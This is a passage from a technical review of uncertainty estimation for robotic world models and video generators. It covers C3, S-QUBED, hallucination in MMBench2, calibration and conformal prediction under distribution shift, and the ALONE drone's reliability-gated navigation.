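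Mei and colleagues acknowledge that C3's theoretical guarantee applies only within the training distribution. In their survey of robotic video models, they repeat this limit for both C3 and S-QUBED, which is described below. They also report that video models faced with a new task tend to imitate the closest training example, and that they carry over its colours more readily than its shapes. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model may therefore fill the area revealed when the arm moves with a sharp copy of something from a kitchen in its training data.

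*LEGO* (2026) describes a system that converts video filmed by an onlooker into a first-person view. A filter blanks out low-confidence parts of an intermediate image by replacing them with neutral grey. In familiar scenes, the average brightness error was 11.6 in the regions the filter kept and 16.6 in those it discarded. In scenes outside the training data, the figures were 25.9 and 30.7. The filter still picked out the better regions, but those it kept in unfamiliar scenes were worse than those it discarded in familiar ones. A confidence map can therefore rank the regions within a scene correctly even when all of them are unreliable.

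The generator builds each new part of a long video from a limited history of earlier frames. C3's other acknowledged limit is that it may lose track of which patches were uncertain if that history is short. For example, the spoon that the generator invented behind the arm could have a confidence of 0.3 when it first appears. Some frames later, the spoon is part of the frames that the generator continues from, and a spoon lying still on a worktop is easy to predict, so its confidence could rise although no camera has confirmed that it exists. PileBelief guards against this kind of error by letting only executed actions add to the measured state, but C3 has no comparable rule.

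### S-QUBED: one score for a whole request

Two months before C3, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, presented S-QUBED, a method for models that generate videos from text. It gives one score for a whole prompt, with no indication of where in a video the problem lies. Unlike C3, it needs no access to the model's internal features and no training, only the finished videos:

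1. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of the prompt. "A cat doing something" might become "a cat licking its paws".
2. The video model generates ten videos for each version, 100 in all.
3. Other networks convert the detailed prompts and the videos into vectors. The method measures how widely each group of vectors is spread, using entropy.
4. The total uncertainty is the spread of the detailed prompts plus the average spread of the videos made from the same detailed prompt.

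The spread of the prompts is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from a vague request, while the spread of the videos is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. For example, if a model trained on cats and dogs but no lions is asked for a lion, it might produce a large cat in one video and a barking one in the next.

This division is attractive because C3 has nothing like it, but the labels don't always fit. Suppose a user requests a video of a fair die landing on a table. A good model should produce different faces across videos, and S-QUBED would count that variation as epistemic, although no amount of training data could remove it. A model that always produces the same face would appear to have less epistemic uncertainty. Consistent mistakes can also make epistemic uncertainty look low. When Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar asked a model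 for a video of "Jeff Einstein", it showed Albert Einstein. If all ten videos for each detailed prompt showed Albert, their spread would be small.

The proof that the two parts add up to the uncertainty of the video also contains a mistake. The sum is the uncertainty of the video and the detailed prompt together. For example, if two equally likely detailed prompts always lead to the same video, there is no uncertainty about the video, but the formula still adds one bit for the choice of prompt. The score therefore overstates the total whenever different detailed prompts produce the same video.

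The researchers tested S-QUBED with NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 model on prompts from two video collections. They did not use the ECE, because it requires every answer to be right or wrong, whereas generated videos vary in how close they are to the real one. C3 later solved this by using a threshold to turn each error into a yes-or-no label. For S-QUBED, the researchers instead checked whether videos with higher uncertainty were less similar to the real video, as measured by CLIP, the image-and-text model that 3D-Belief also uses. They found this negative correlation at the 99% confidence level on Panda-70M, but only at 89.9% on VidGen-1M, short of the usual 95%.

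These percentages measure how unlikely it is that the relationship arose by chance, not how strong it is. The researchers chose CLIP as their measure of video accuracy using ten prompts that people had ranked by vagueness, after three other measures showed no significant relationship with that ranking.

Generating 100 videos per prompt takes a lot of compute, and the researchers could not test Veo 3 because they were limited to 5 to 20 videos a month. C3 is far more practical for a robot that has to choose its next movement because it needs only one video, and its confidence estimates for each region are more useful than a single estimate for the whole task.

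A score can also cover a short stretch of video. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to give each group of eight predicted frames one hallucination score, so that a robot learning from imagined videos can take their reliability into account. The training target is the average of content similarity, depth similarity, motion similarity and image quality. If two completions are equally wrong, the sharper one would therefore get the lower hallucination score.

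## MMBench2: what happens outside the training data

Mei and colleagues tested C3 in altered kitchens but kept the same robot arm and kind of room. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested a world model on whole tasks missing from its training data. They argue that world models hallucinate mainly in situations that their training data rarely or never included, and that the solution is better data rather than a new architecture.

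MMBench2 is a collection of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and arcade games. It records the action and reward at every step. Every task also has a running simulator, so researchers can collect more data wherever a model fails. The model's training data covered 200 of the tasks and excluded the other ten. The amount of data per task varies widely. The 20 tasks with the most video, mainly Atari games, supply 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%.

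The model has 350 million parameters and follows the design of Dreamer 4, which uses two networks trained one after the other instead of the recurrent memory of earlier Dreamer agents. First, a tokenizer learns to compress each video frame into a code of 4,096 numbers and to reconstruct the frame from it. Then a dynamics model learns to predict the next frame's code from the earlier codes and the agent's actions. Like a diffusion model, it starts from random noise and refines its prediction in several steps.

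### Failures at three stages

Hansen and Wang call any output a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't match reality. They distinguish three types:

- **Perceptual:** the tokenizer's reconstruction of a frame already differs from the frame, before the model has predicted anything.
- **Action-marginalized:** the dynamics model largely ignores the agent's action and predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. To find such cases, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between examples. If the wrong actions raise the prediction error by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
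- **Scene-diverging:** over several steps, the predicted video departs from what is physically possible. In the game Pong, for example, a ball that has gone out of play jumps back in.

For the last type they compare the prediction with a video that simply repeats the last real frame:

ΔPSNR = PSNR of the predicted video − PSNR of the repeated frame.

PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely the predicted video matches the real one. If ΔPSNR is zero or negative, the prediction is no better than a still image, and the scene counts as divergent.

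### A maze with the wrong walls

Hansen and Wang illustrate perceptual hallucination with a maze that the model has never seen. The tokenizer may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data instead. The dynamics model then bases its predictions on those walls, so a planner could send the agent through an opening that doesn't exist.

The completions in the earlier sections filled in areas that a sensor had not covered. Here the walls were in full view, but the tokenizer replaced them with familiar ones. This is a hallucination in the strict sense because it contradicts an observation. A provenance label wouldn't help, because it would correctly mark the walls as "observed" even though the content stored under that label was wrong.

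A Bayesian example illustrates how a model can make such a mistake with high confidence. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 training mazes a prior of 0.001 and every other layout a prior of zero. The image of a new maze fits all 1,000 badly, but it fits one of them a million times better than each of the others. The posterior for that maze is 1,000,000 / 1,000,999, or 99.9%. The true layout stays at zero because zero times any likelihood is zero. A tokenizer doesn't do this calculation, but its output is also limited to the layouts its codes can express.

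On ten of the training tasks, the tokenizer's reconstructions scored 38.3 dB, a typical error of about 1% of the brightness range. On the ten unseen tasks they scored 17.3 dB, an error of about 14%. Wan 2.1 VAE, a general video tokenizer trained on far more data, scored 36.5 dB and 36.6 dB on the same two sets. Both tokenizers encode each frame with the same number of values, so code size can't explain the difference.

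The comparison fits the coverage argument, but the training method may also contribute. Training hides up to 90% of the patches in each frame and scores the tokenizer only on the hidden ones. This teaches the tokenizer to fill in patches from familiar patterns, which could make it more likely to draw a familiar wall where the image shows a new one. Testing this would require a second tokenizer trained on the same videos without hidden patches.

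A robot could at least compare the camera image with the reconstruction and detect the mistake before it plans anything. Zollicoffer and colleagues' agent makes a similar comparison to reject corrupted images.

### The warning signals

Once the model is imagining the future, there is no camera image to compare with. Hansen and Wang therefore compute three signals from the model itself, without labels or extra training. Written out, with ẑ for the predicted code of the next frame, they are

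round-trip residual: u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

flow instability: u_f = average of ‖x̂_k − x̂_(k−1)‖ over the later refinement steps

seed variance: u_s = average of ‖ẑ_i − mean of all ẑ_i‖² over N random seeds.

The round-trip residual measures how much the predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The two codes differ if the image is unlike anything the tokenizer can represent. Flow instability measures changes in x̂_k, the model's estimate of the finished code at refinement step k. The estimate settles quickly when the context and action clearly determine the outcome, and otherwise it keeps changing. Seed variance is the spread of predictions from different starting noise, as in the five runs of Vuong and colleagues' video model, and it doesn't require an ensemble of separate networks.

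All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang correct for this by dividing each signal by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next in that task:

u_norm = u / m.

They tested the corrected signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks. The rank correlation with ΔPSNR was about −0.80 for all three, so predictions with a high signal tended to be worse. They also measured how well each signal identifies failures. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

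| Predictor | Ignored actions | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone predicts divergence about as well as the three signals, and slightly better than the round-trip residual, probably because motion affects both the corrected signals and ΔPSNR. Two invented tasks show how this could happen. In both, the model's video scores 30 dB and the uncorrected signal is 1. In the first, little moves, so the repeated frame scores 35 dB and ΔPSNR is −5. In the second, a lot moves, so the repeated frame scores 20 dB and ΔPSNR is +10. With m at 0.5 and 2, the corrected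 signals are 2 and 0.5. The task with the lower ΔPSNR therefore has the higher corrected signal, even though the uncorrected signal is the same for both. Part of the −0.80 may arise this way. The signals are still clearly better than motion at identifying ignored actions.

The maze gives another reason to doubt the round-trip residual. An image with the walls of a training maze resembles the training data, so it could survive the round trip almost unchanged and produce no warning. Still, the corrected residual averaged 3.86 on the ten unseen tasks, compared with 1.33 on ten that the model had trained on.

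### What more data repaired

Hansen and Wang first changed only how often the existing data appeared in training. By default, the program samples all frames equally, so tasks with long videos dominate. Coverage-aware sampling weights all tasks equally, which gives the 20 smallest tasks roughly fourteen times their former weight. After 30,000 further training steps for each network, ΔPSNR on held-out videos from the 200 tasks rose by 0.88 dB, equivalent to about 18% less squared error. Some of this gain could come from the extra training, but the sampling itself also helps modestly. Two versions with the same amount of extra training, which differed only in how the dynamics model's data were sampled, were 0.46 dB apart.

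Reweighting did almost nothing for the ten unseen tasks, where ΔPSNR was −12.4 dB before and −12.5 dB after, because it can't add a maze that is missing from the data. For these tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories per task in several ways and retrained the model on them, together with new trajectories from ten familiar tasks. In the curiosity method, the agent uses the model to simulate candidate action sequences and carries out the one with the highest round-trip residual, so it gathers data where the model is likely to be wrong.

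| New data | Networks retrained | Reconstruction | ΔPSNR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Dynamics model | 17.2 dB | −11.3 dB | – |
| Agent takes no action | Both | 34.7 dB | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | Both | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | Both | 36.1 dB | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Trained expert policy | Both | 35.9 dB | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
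| Human play | Both | 37.1 dB | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | Both | 37.9 dB | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

The second row confirms how much depends on perception. Retraining the dynamics model alone barely helped, because the tokenizer still gave it codes for the wrong scene. Training the tokenizer on the new tasks as well brought a gain of 14 dB, even with random actions.

The task score measures how well an agent performs when it plans with the model, on a scale where acting at random scores 0.118. Retraining on data collected through curiosity reached about 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data. Retraining on data from random actions or no actions gave a lower score than using no new data, even though the predicted videos were far better, possibly because the planner starts its search from the actions of a policy that imitates the data, and random actions are poor examples to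 imitate. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

The retraining results are the best evidence for Hansen and Wang's claim because they come from interventions. Changing the data while keeping the same architecture removed most of the error. Each data source had 50 trajectories per task, but the agent that took no actions visited few different states and its data helped least, so variety evidently matters as well as quantity. Resemblance to the test also matters. Human play data helped most on test videos of human play (+5.6 dB, against +3.4 for curiosity data), but curiosity data helped more on videos of the expert policy (+2.7 against +2.2).

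The correlations are weaker evidence because they relate the warning signals to error, and neither measures coverage. Hansen and Wang map where the agent went in four tasks and find higher residuals in rarely visited places, but the same thing can make a place both rarely visited and hard to predict. A collision, for instance, is uncommon in the data and harder to predict than free movement. Nearest-neighbour distance, a more direct measure of how unfamiliar a state is, predicted scene divergence much less well than motion did. The number of frames per task was barely better than chance as a predictor, but this is weak evidence because a swinging pendulum needs fewer frames than a dungeon game.

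The experiments also don't rule out architecture as a cause. They cover one design at one size, and a better tokenizer might make fewer such mistakes with the same data. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their findings, which come from simulation, may not carry over to larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors and partial observability.

Partial observability is the more serious limit. At the half-open door, data from more homes can bring a model's estimate closer to the correct 80%, but the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, so the expected Brier score can't fall below 0.16. When the door is closed and none of the room is visible, the model can learn only how common tables are behind doors of that kind, and the lowest achievable score is usually worse.

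Seed variance doesn't fall to zero there either, because even a perfectly trained model generates a table in some samples but not in others. Hansen and Wang describe this signal as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but here all of it is aleatoric. An agent that used it as a curiosity reward would keep returning to closed doors, even though further training can't reduce the variance there. Their experiments use the round-trip residual for curiosity instead.

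Like C3's labels, ΔPSNR can also count a reasonable guess about a hidden room as an error. Alrasheed and colleagues warn that the error-based labels in their tests of MEND would have the same problem wherever an action can have several outcomes.

### Confidence in unfamiliar places

A model could still be useful in a new environment if its confidence fell along with its accuracy, but training does little to make this happen. The loss rewards correct probabilities for inputs in the training data, and no term in it pushes the output towards 0.5 for inputs outside that data.

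Recalibration after training has the same problem. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant T chosen on held-out data. For a yes-or-no question, this divides the log-odds by T. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a room having a table, and in homes it is right 80% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and should be 1.39, so T = 2.12 corrects the output to 0.8. In warehouses, where only 10% of the rooms assigned 0.95 have a table, the output is still corrected to 0.8 because T was fitted only to homes.

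In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers for images, text and advertising clicks, distorting the images in 16 ways at five strengths. Every method's calibration worsened as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but lost its advantage under stronger shift, and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Ensembles performed best in most tests, and an ensemble of five networks provided most of the benefit.

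In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as a different hospital scanner or region. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration for both groups. Adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data also helped single models. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, which is a drawback for a robot that spends most of its time in familiar places.

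*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the calibration error of current image models can fall under distribution shift. These models tend to be underconfident on familiar images, so a drop in accuracy can bring it closer to their confidence. If a model's confidence is 0.7 and it is right 80% of the time, its calibration error is 0.1. If its confidence is still 0.7 in a new place and it is right 70% of the time, the error is zero, although the model has become less accurate and its confidence has not changed.

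Large pretrained models are not a dependable safeguard either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model had an expected calibration error of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce it (0.403). Ensembles reduced the error only partly. An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. Because clouds hide the ground, this test is closer to the problem of unobserved regions than the others, but the models classified images rather than predicting what was under the clouds.

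### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction, based on the model's errors on held-out cases, rather than correcting the model's probabilities. Seo and colleagues used it to set the threshold of their safety filter.

Suppose a world model predicts how far the far wall is behind a closed door. An engineer opens 19 doors, records the size of each error and sorts them. The 18th smallest is 1.2 m. At the next door, the robot uses the model's prediction plus or minus 1.2 m. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, it is among the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20, so the interval contains the wall 90% of the time. In general, with K held-out errors and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error at rank

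(K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and the interval contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The argument makes no assumption about the model, so the 90% holds even for a poor one, which gets a wide margin. However, the 90% is an average over all doors. If 80% of the rooms are small offices where the interval always contains the wall, and 20% are halls where it does so half the time, the average is 90%, but a robot in front of a hall has only a 50% chance of getting an interval that contains the wall. The 90% also averages over the possible sets of 19 doors, so one particular set may give a margin that is too narrow.

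The equal chance for every rank depends on the errors being exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the errors doesn't change their joint distribution. Errors from nineteen homes and one warehouse aren't exchangeable, because the warehouse error is more likely to be the largest. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice.

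Calibration can fail even when a robot stays in the same environment. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested a released world model's one-step predictions for a real robot arm. The model, which is of the same type that MEND uses, made larger errors when the arm moved further. They calibrated on data with mostly small movements and tested on data with mostly large ones, as might happen when a new planner takes over. Margins meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% as the shift grew, although the model, the arm and the physics stayed the same.

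### What the corrections assume

The standard repair, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives each held-out error a weight:

w(x) = frequency of situation x in use / frequency of x in the calibration data.

If large movements make up 20% of the calibration data and 80% of the movements in use, each of their errors gets a weight of 4, and each error on a small movement gets a weight of 1/4. The margin is then set from the ranking of the weighted errors. A classifier trained to distinguish calibration situations from those in use can estimate the weights without knowing the outcomes. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, a situation that it assigns to the new set with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

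In Mittal and Gupta's strongest shift, estimated weights raised coverage from 55.0% to 90.9%, but left the 500 calibration errors with only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 to limit this loss reduced coverage to 83.8%. The test was favourable because Mittal and Gupta drew the calibration and test data from the same 192 recorded transitions and created the shift from a single known feature, the size of the movement. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, not a whole imagined sequence.

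Weighting relies on two assumptions, and the examples in this section break both. The first is that every situation encountered in use also occurs in the calibration data. A new maze doesn't, and reweighting the old mazes can't make up for its absence. The second is that the same situation leads to the same distribution of outcomes, a condition that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls covariate shift. This holds for Mittal and Gupta's arm, because physics doesn't depend on the planner, but it often fails for a hidden room. The strip of floor and the chair look the same in the home and the warehouse, but the chance of a table is 80% in one and 10% in the other. If such views are equally common in both, every weight is 1 and the correction changes nothing. Collecting more views from the doorway doesn't help, because they don't show the part of the room that differs.

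Robust conformal prediction replaces the second assumption with a limit on how far the distribution can shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version that holds for every new distribution within a distance r of the old one. Someone has to choose r in advance, and a larger r means wider margins. If r is the greatest possible change in the probability of any event, 90% coverage after a shift of 0.05 requires 95% coverage before it. The probability of a table changes by 0.7 between the home and the warehouse, so only the answer "table or no table" still has a 90% guarantee.

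## ALONE: a drone that looks only when its map is unreliable

A conformal margin or a recalibrated probability is useful to a robot only if it changes what the robot does. In Yang and colleagues' drone navigation system, ALONE, the drone uses the model's confidence both to choose its next move and to decide whether it needs a new depth image. Most navigation systems observe the route continuously. Yang and colleagues assume another task may need the same camera, so the drone should fly from its internal map while that map is good enough.

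### A belief over local shapes

The map covers a box around the drone, 20 m long, 20 m wide and 4 m high, with 640,000 voxels. A separate probability for each voxel could not express that an obstacle stands in one of two places, the problem with the two passages in the section on floor plans. ALONE therefore describes the box in larger pieces. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns 512 codes for local patterns of filled and free voxels. It represents the box as a grid of 50 × 50 codes, each for a column about 40 cm wide. The belief gives every code k a probability at every grid position λ:

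b_λ(k) = P(code k at position λ | actions and depth images so far).

If a column contains one thin pole that is equally likely to be at its left or right edge, two codes get probability 0.5 each, and every sample drawn from the belief has exactly one pole. The belief can represent this kind of either-or only within a column, because it treats different columns as independent. Two passages 4 m apart are in different columns, so the belief can't represent that exactly one of them is open.

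An update has up to three steps:

1. **Move.** The program draws sample maps from the belief, decodes them into voxels, and shifts and turns them to match the drone's own movement. It then encodes them again, and the resulting codes form the new distribution.
2. **Complete.** A network fills in structure that the drone has not observed and outputs new probabilities for all codes. This is the prior.
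3. **Correct.** If there is a depth image, the program converts it into evidence about surfaces, allowing for camera noise. A second network combines this evidence with the prior to give the posterior. Without an image, the prior becomes the new belief.

Both networks train with log loss against the true layout, which a flight simulator supplies. Training sequences are six steps long, and each step has a 20% chance of including a depth image, so the networks often have to continue from their own earlier predictions.

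A new image changes the map only slightly when averaged over the whole box. At the steps with an image, the image raised the occupied IoU from 0.770 to 0.785 in one type of test scene and from 0.681 to 0.701 in the other. The camera covers only 87° horizontally, and the box includes the space behind the drone. An image is useful when it shows the few voxels that the drone needs to cross next.

### A map of where the map is right

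The path planner needs a single map, so the program picks the most probable code at each position and decodes the chosen codes into filled and free voxels. This discards the alternatives, and the map doesn't show whether a chosen code had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

A third network therefore reads the full belief and outputs a reliability for each voxel ξ:

π(ξ) = P(the planner's map is right at ξ).

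The training label is 1 if the decoded voxel agrees with the simulator and 0 if it doesn't. C3's probe learns from the video generator's errors in much the same way, but it needs an error threshold. ALONE doesn't need one because each voxel is either filled or free.

A correct reliability map is more useful to a planner than the entropy of the belief because it shows which part of a column is in doubt. In the column with the pole, the entropy is 1 bit, even though both codes leave the middle free. The reliability map gives 1 to the voxels in the middle and 0.5 to those at the two edges.

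However, a voxel's reliability does not show whether the drone observed it or predicted it. A voxel that the camera has just covered and one behind a pillar in a regular row can both have a reliability of 0.98. ALONE's planner distinguishes only reliable from unreliable space. That may be enough for choosing a move, but after a crash an engineer could not tell from the reliability map whether the drone had hit something it misperceived or something it never saw. *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025), which describes a system that adds predicted geometry to a robot's map, lists planners that distinguish predicted from observed space as future work.

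The idea of storing confidence separately from occupancy is older than these learned models. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (Agha-mohammadi, Heiden and colleagues, 2020) attaches a confidence value to each voxel's occupancy and partly preserves the dependence between voxels. In real-world experiments, its confidence values matched the map's errors much better than those of traditional grids.

### Choosing a move and requesting a look

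The planner searches the decoded map for a path to the goal and proposes short manoeuvres that avoid all voxels marked as filled. Each manoeuvre has a cost, which depends on how well it follows the path and how much clearance it leaves. The drone carries out

the cheapest manoeuvre for which the lowest π(ξ) along the way is at least 0.97.

If no manoeuvre qualifies, it stops. It requests a depth image only if two conditions hold:

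- **The doubt matters.** The chosen manoeuvre costs more than a set limit, and it costs more than the cheapest one by at least a set margin.
- **A look would help.** From its present position, the camera would cover at least a set share of the unreliable voxels on the cheapest manoeuvre.

In an invented example, the cost limit is 3 and the margin is 1:

| Manoeuvre | Cost | Lowest reliability along the way |
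|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Slight bend | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Sharp bend | 4.0 | 0.99 |
| Stop | 10.0 | – |

The drone takes the slight bend without requesting an image, because the detour adds almost nothing to the path's cost. If the reliability of the slight bend falls to 0.95, only the sharp bend and stopping remain. The sharp bend has a cost of 4.0, which is over the limit and 3.0 more than going straight. The drone now requests an image if the camera can see enough of the doubtful voxels straight ahead. If a pillar hides them, the drone flies the sharp bend without an image. Only a pillar with a reliability of at least 0.97 counts as blocking the view, so a doubtful pillar cannot stop the drone from requesting the image that would check it.

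Both conditions depend on low values in the reliability map. If the map misses an obstacle and the spot has a reliability of 0.99, neither condition prompts the drone to look there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' robot had a similar problem when its map wrongly showed a corridor as blocked and the robot never went to check.

*Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that instead checks predictions against later images. The simulated robot uses a predicted map both to choose viewpoints and to avoid collisions. At two of the viewpoints it chose, 53.5% and 35.0% of the new surface it expected to see did not exist. The filter drops a predicted point once at least two camera views have covered its location and shown no surface nearby, and restores the point if later views show one. From two starting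 positions where mapping had gone badly, the filter raised the share of the scene's surface that the robot covered from 31% to 47% and from 84% to 96%.

This evidence comes from the robot's current surroundings, so it could expose mistakes that a reliability map trained elsewhere would miss. But the filter counts a location as viewed even when an obstacle blocked the view, so it can delete a correct guess about the space behind it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend requiring stronger evidence to remove a point from collision checks than to remove it from the choice of viewpoints.

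They also found that a better map doesn't always improve the result. Adding all the surfaces the prediction had missed made the robot map faster at first but lowered its final coverage by 0.026. Even the true map raised final coverage by only 0.031.

### Seven images in fifty metres

Yang and colleagues flew the simulated drone through two types of scene. Lattice has obstacles in a repeating pattern with small displacements, and Trap has passages at random positions hidden behind other obstacles. Each method made 100 flights per scene type, over a distance of 50 m. Looks and times are medians for the successful flights:

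| Map and rule for looking | Lattice: success | Looks | Time | Trap: success | Looks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALONE | 98% | 7 | 80 s | 97% | 16 | 121 s |
| Occupancy map, every decision step | 96% | 981 | 99 s | 97% | 2,266 | 225 s |
| Occupancy map, every second | 64% | 230 | 228 s | 28% | 305 | 291 s |
| Recurrent model, ALONE's rule | 59% | 7 | 82 s | 75% | 18 | 115 s |
| ALONE's map, every 4 s | 99% | 20 | 79 s | 100% | 30 | 116 s |
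| ALONE's map, every 16 s | 98% | 6 | 86 s | 53% | 18 | 284 s |

ALONE's drone took an image on 0.9% of its decision steps in Lattice and 1.3% in Trap. These percentages are low partly because the drone makes ten decisions a second and moves only about 6 cm between them in Lattice. Measured by distance, it took roughly one image for every 7 m of flight in Lattice and every 3 m in Trap. It still needed far fewer images than the occupancy map, which took about a thousand in Lattice to reach the same success rate.

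The completed map also made the flights faster, especially in Trap. The occupancy map has no readings behind the obstacles, so the drone has to search blindly for hidden passages.

The reliability map separates good parts of the estimate from bad ones. Over all voxels in Lattice, the occupied IoU was 0.768. Among the 63% of voxels with a reliability of at least 0.97, it was 0.981. In Trap, it rose from 0.692 to 0.958, but only 48% of the voxels passed the threshold. The IoUs for occupied and free voxels together imply an error rate. Each is

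correct voxels of that class / (correct voxels of that class + all errors).

If the reported IoUs describe the pooled voxels, the error rate in the reliable part of Lattice is about 0.5%, compared with 8% over all voxels. The IoUs in the reliable part are 0.981 for occupied voxels and 0.993 for free ones, which correspond to about 52 correct occupied voxels and 142 correct free ones for every error.

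The recurrent baseline is a recurrent state-space model, the design behind Dreamer, with the same training data, reliability network and rule for looking as ALONE. It looked about as often as ALONE, but its success rate fell to 59% in Lattice and 75% in Trap. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in places where its map was wrong. In Lattice, its occupied IoU above the threshold was only 0.859. Like C3's probe, the reliability network can use only the information it receives, and the recurrent model sometimes distorted the layout of the obstacles. The baseline looked so rarely partly because confident mistakes don't trigger a look.

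ALONE's rule for when to look contributed less than its map. In Lattice, a drone that had the same map but looked every 16 seconds did just as well, using six images. In Trap, that interval was too long and success fell to 53%, but looking every 4 seconds brought 100% success with 30 images. A rule that responded to any uncertainty, whether or not it affected the next move, succeeded in 100% of flights in Lattice with 21 images and 97% in Trap with 32. With 100 flights each, the differences between 97% and 100% could be chance. ALONE's rule needs few images in both scenes, and nobody has to choose an interval for each.

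### What a regular layout is worth

Yang and colleagues also tested ALONE without learned completion. In Lattice, completion raised the occupied IoU by 0.361, from 0.405 to 0.766. When the researchers placed the same obstacles at random, completion raised it by only 0.094, from 0.447 to 0.541. The random obstacles weren't harder to map in general, since the version without completion did slightly better among them than in Lattice. But the model could no longer predict the next obstacle from the previous ones.

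Yang and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the model on random layouts, and the result means different things in the two cases.

If they did, the gain of 0.094 is roughly how much a learned prior helps when obstacles have familiar shapes but unpredictable positions. The model can complete the back of a half-seen pillar, but it can't predict where the next pillar is. About three quarters of the gain in Lattice would then come from the regular spacing. The remaining uncertainty would be mostly aleatoric, so more training scenes would not help much, and the drone would have to look more often.

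If they did not, the test is one of distribution shift. A model trained on Lattice might continue the regular pattern and put pillars where there are none. The gain of 0.094 would then be the benefit from completing familiar shapes minus the harm from misplaced pillars, and a retrained model might do better. Completion would still have helped on balance, which is reassuring, but the reliability map would be a serious concern because it could mark the gap between two expected pillars as reliably free when a pillar stands there.

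Calibration figures for the random scene would help to separate the two cases, since a retrained model should assign high uncertainty to the positions, which it can't predict. The published comparison gives only IoUs. It also includes no flights, so the weaker prior's effect on crashes and the number of extra looks is unknown.

### From one voxel to a whole path

The threshold of 0.97 sounds strict, but it applies to single voxels. If a manoeuvre crosses 100 voxels, each has a reliability of exactly 0.97 and their errors are independent, the chance that the map is right about all of them is

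0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. An error here is serious. The planner proposes only manoeuvres through voxels marked as free, so a wrong voxel on the route contains an obstacle.

The result also depends on the size of the voxels. *Lambda-Field* (Laconte, Debain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stretch where every cell has an occupancy probability of 0.1. The calculated risk of a collision is 0.34 if four small cells cover the stretch and 0.19 if two large ones do. With 50 larger voxels instead of 100, the 5% above would become 22%. Lambda-Field avoids this dependence on size by storing a density of obstacles per unit of area, which gives the same risk for any cell size.

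ALONE's 98% success rate shows that a calculation assuming independent voxel errors is far from matching real flights. A drone 50 cm wide and 50 cm high would sweep through about 5,000 voxels in 50 m. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 25 of those voxels would be wrong on average. If the errors were spread evenly and independently, almost no flight would succeed.

Real paths do better for several reasons. The 0.97 is a minimum, and most voxels that meet it are more reliable. At the average error rate of 0.5%, the chance that 100 independent voxels are all correct is about 60%. Errors also occur in groups, because one wrong code changes many voxels at once. If all 100 voxels were right or wrong together, that chance would be 97% even at the minimum reliability. Many errors are probably at the edges of obstacles, and the planner favours routes that keep away from those. New images also correct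 the map before the drone reaches distant voxels.

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured the effect of such grouping for a robot that knows the obstacles but can't follow its path exactly. In one simulated layout, the true collision risk was 1.0%. Treating the points along the path as independent gave 20%, and adding their risks gave 23%. Both methods overestimate because neighbouring points share nearly the same risk, which gets counted repeatedly. With more points, the independent estimate approaches 100% for any path, as *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) also notes.

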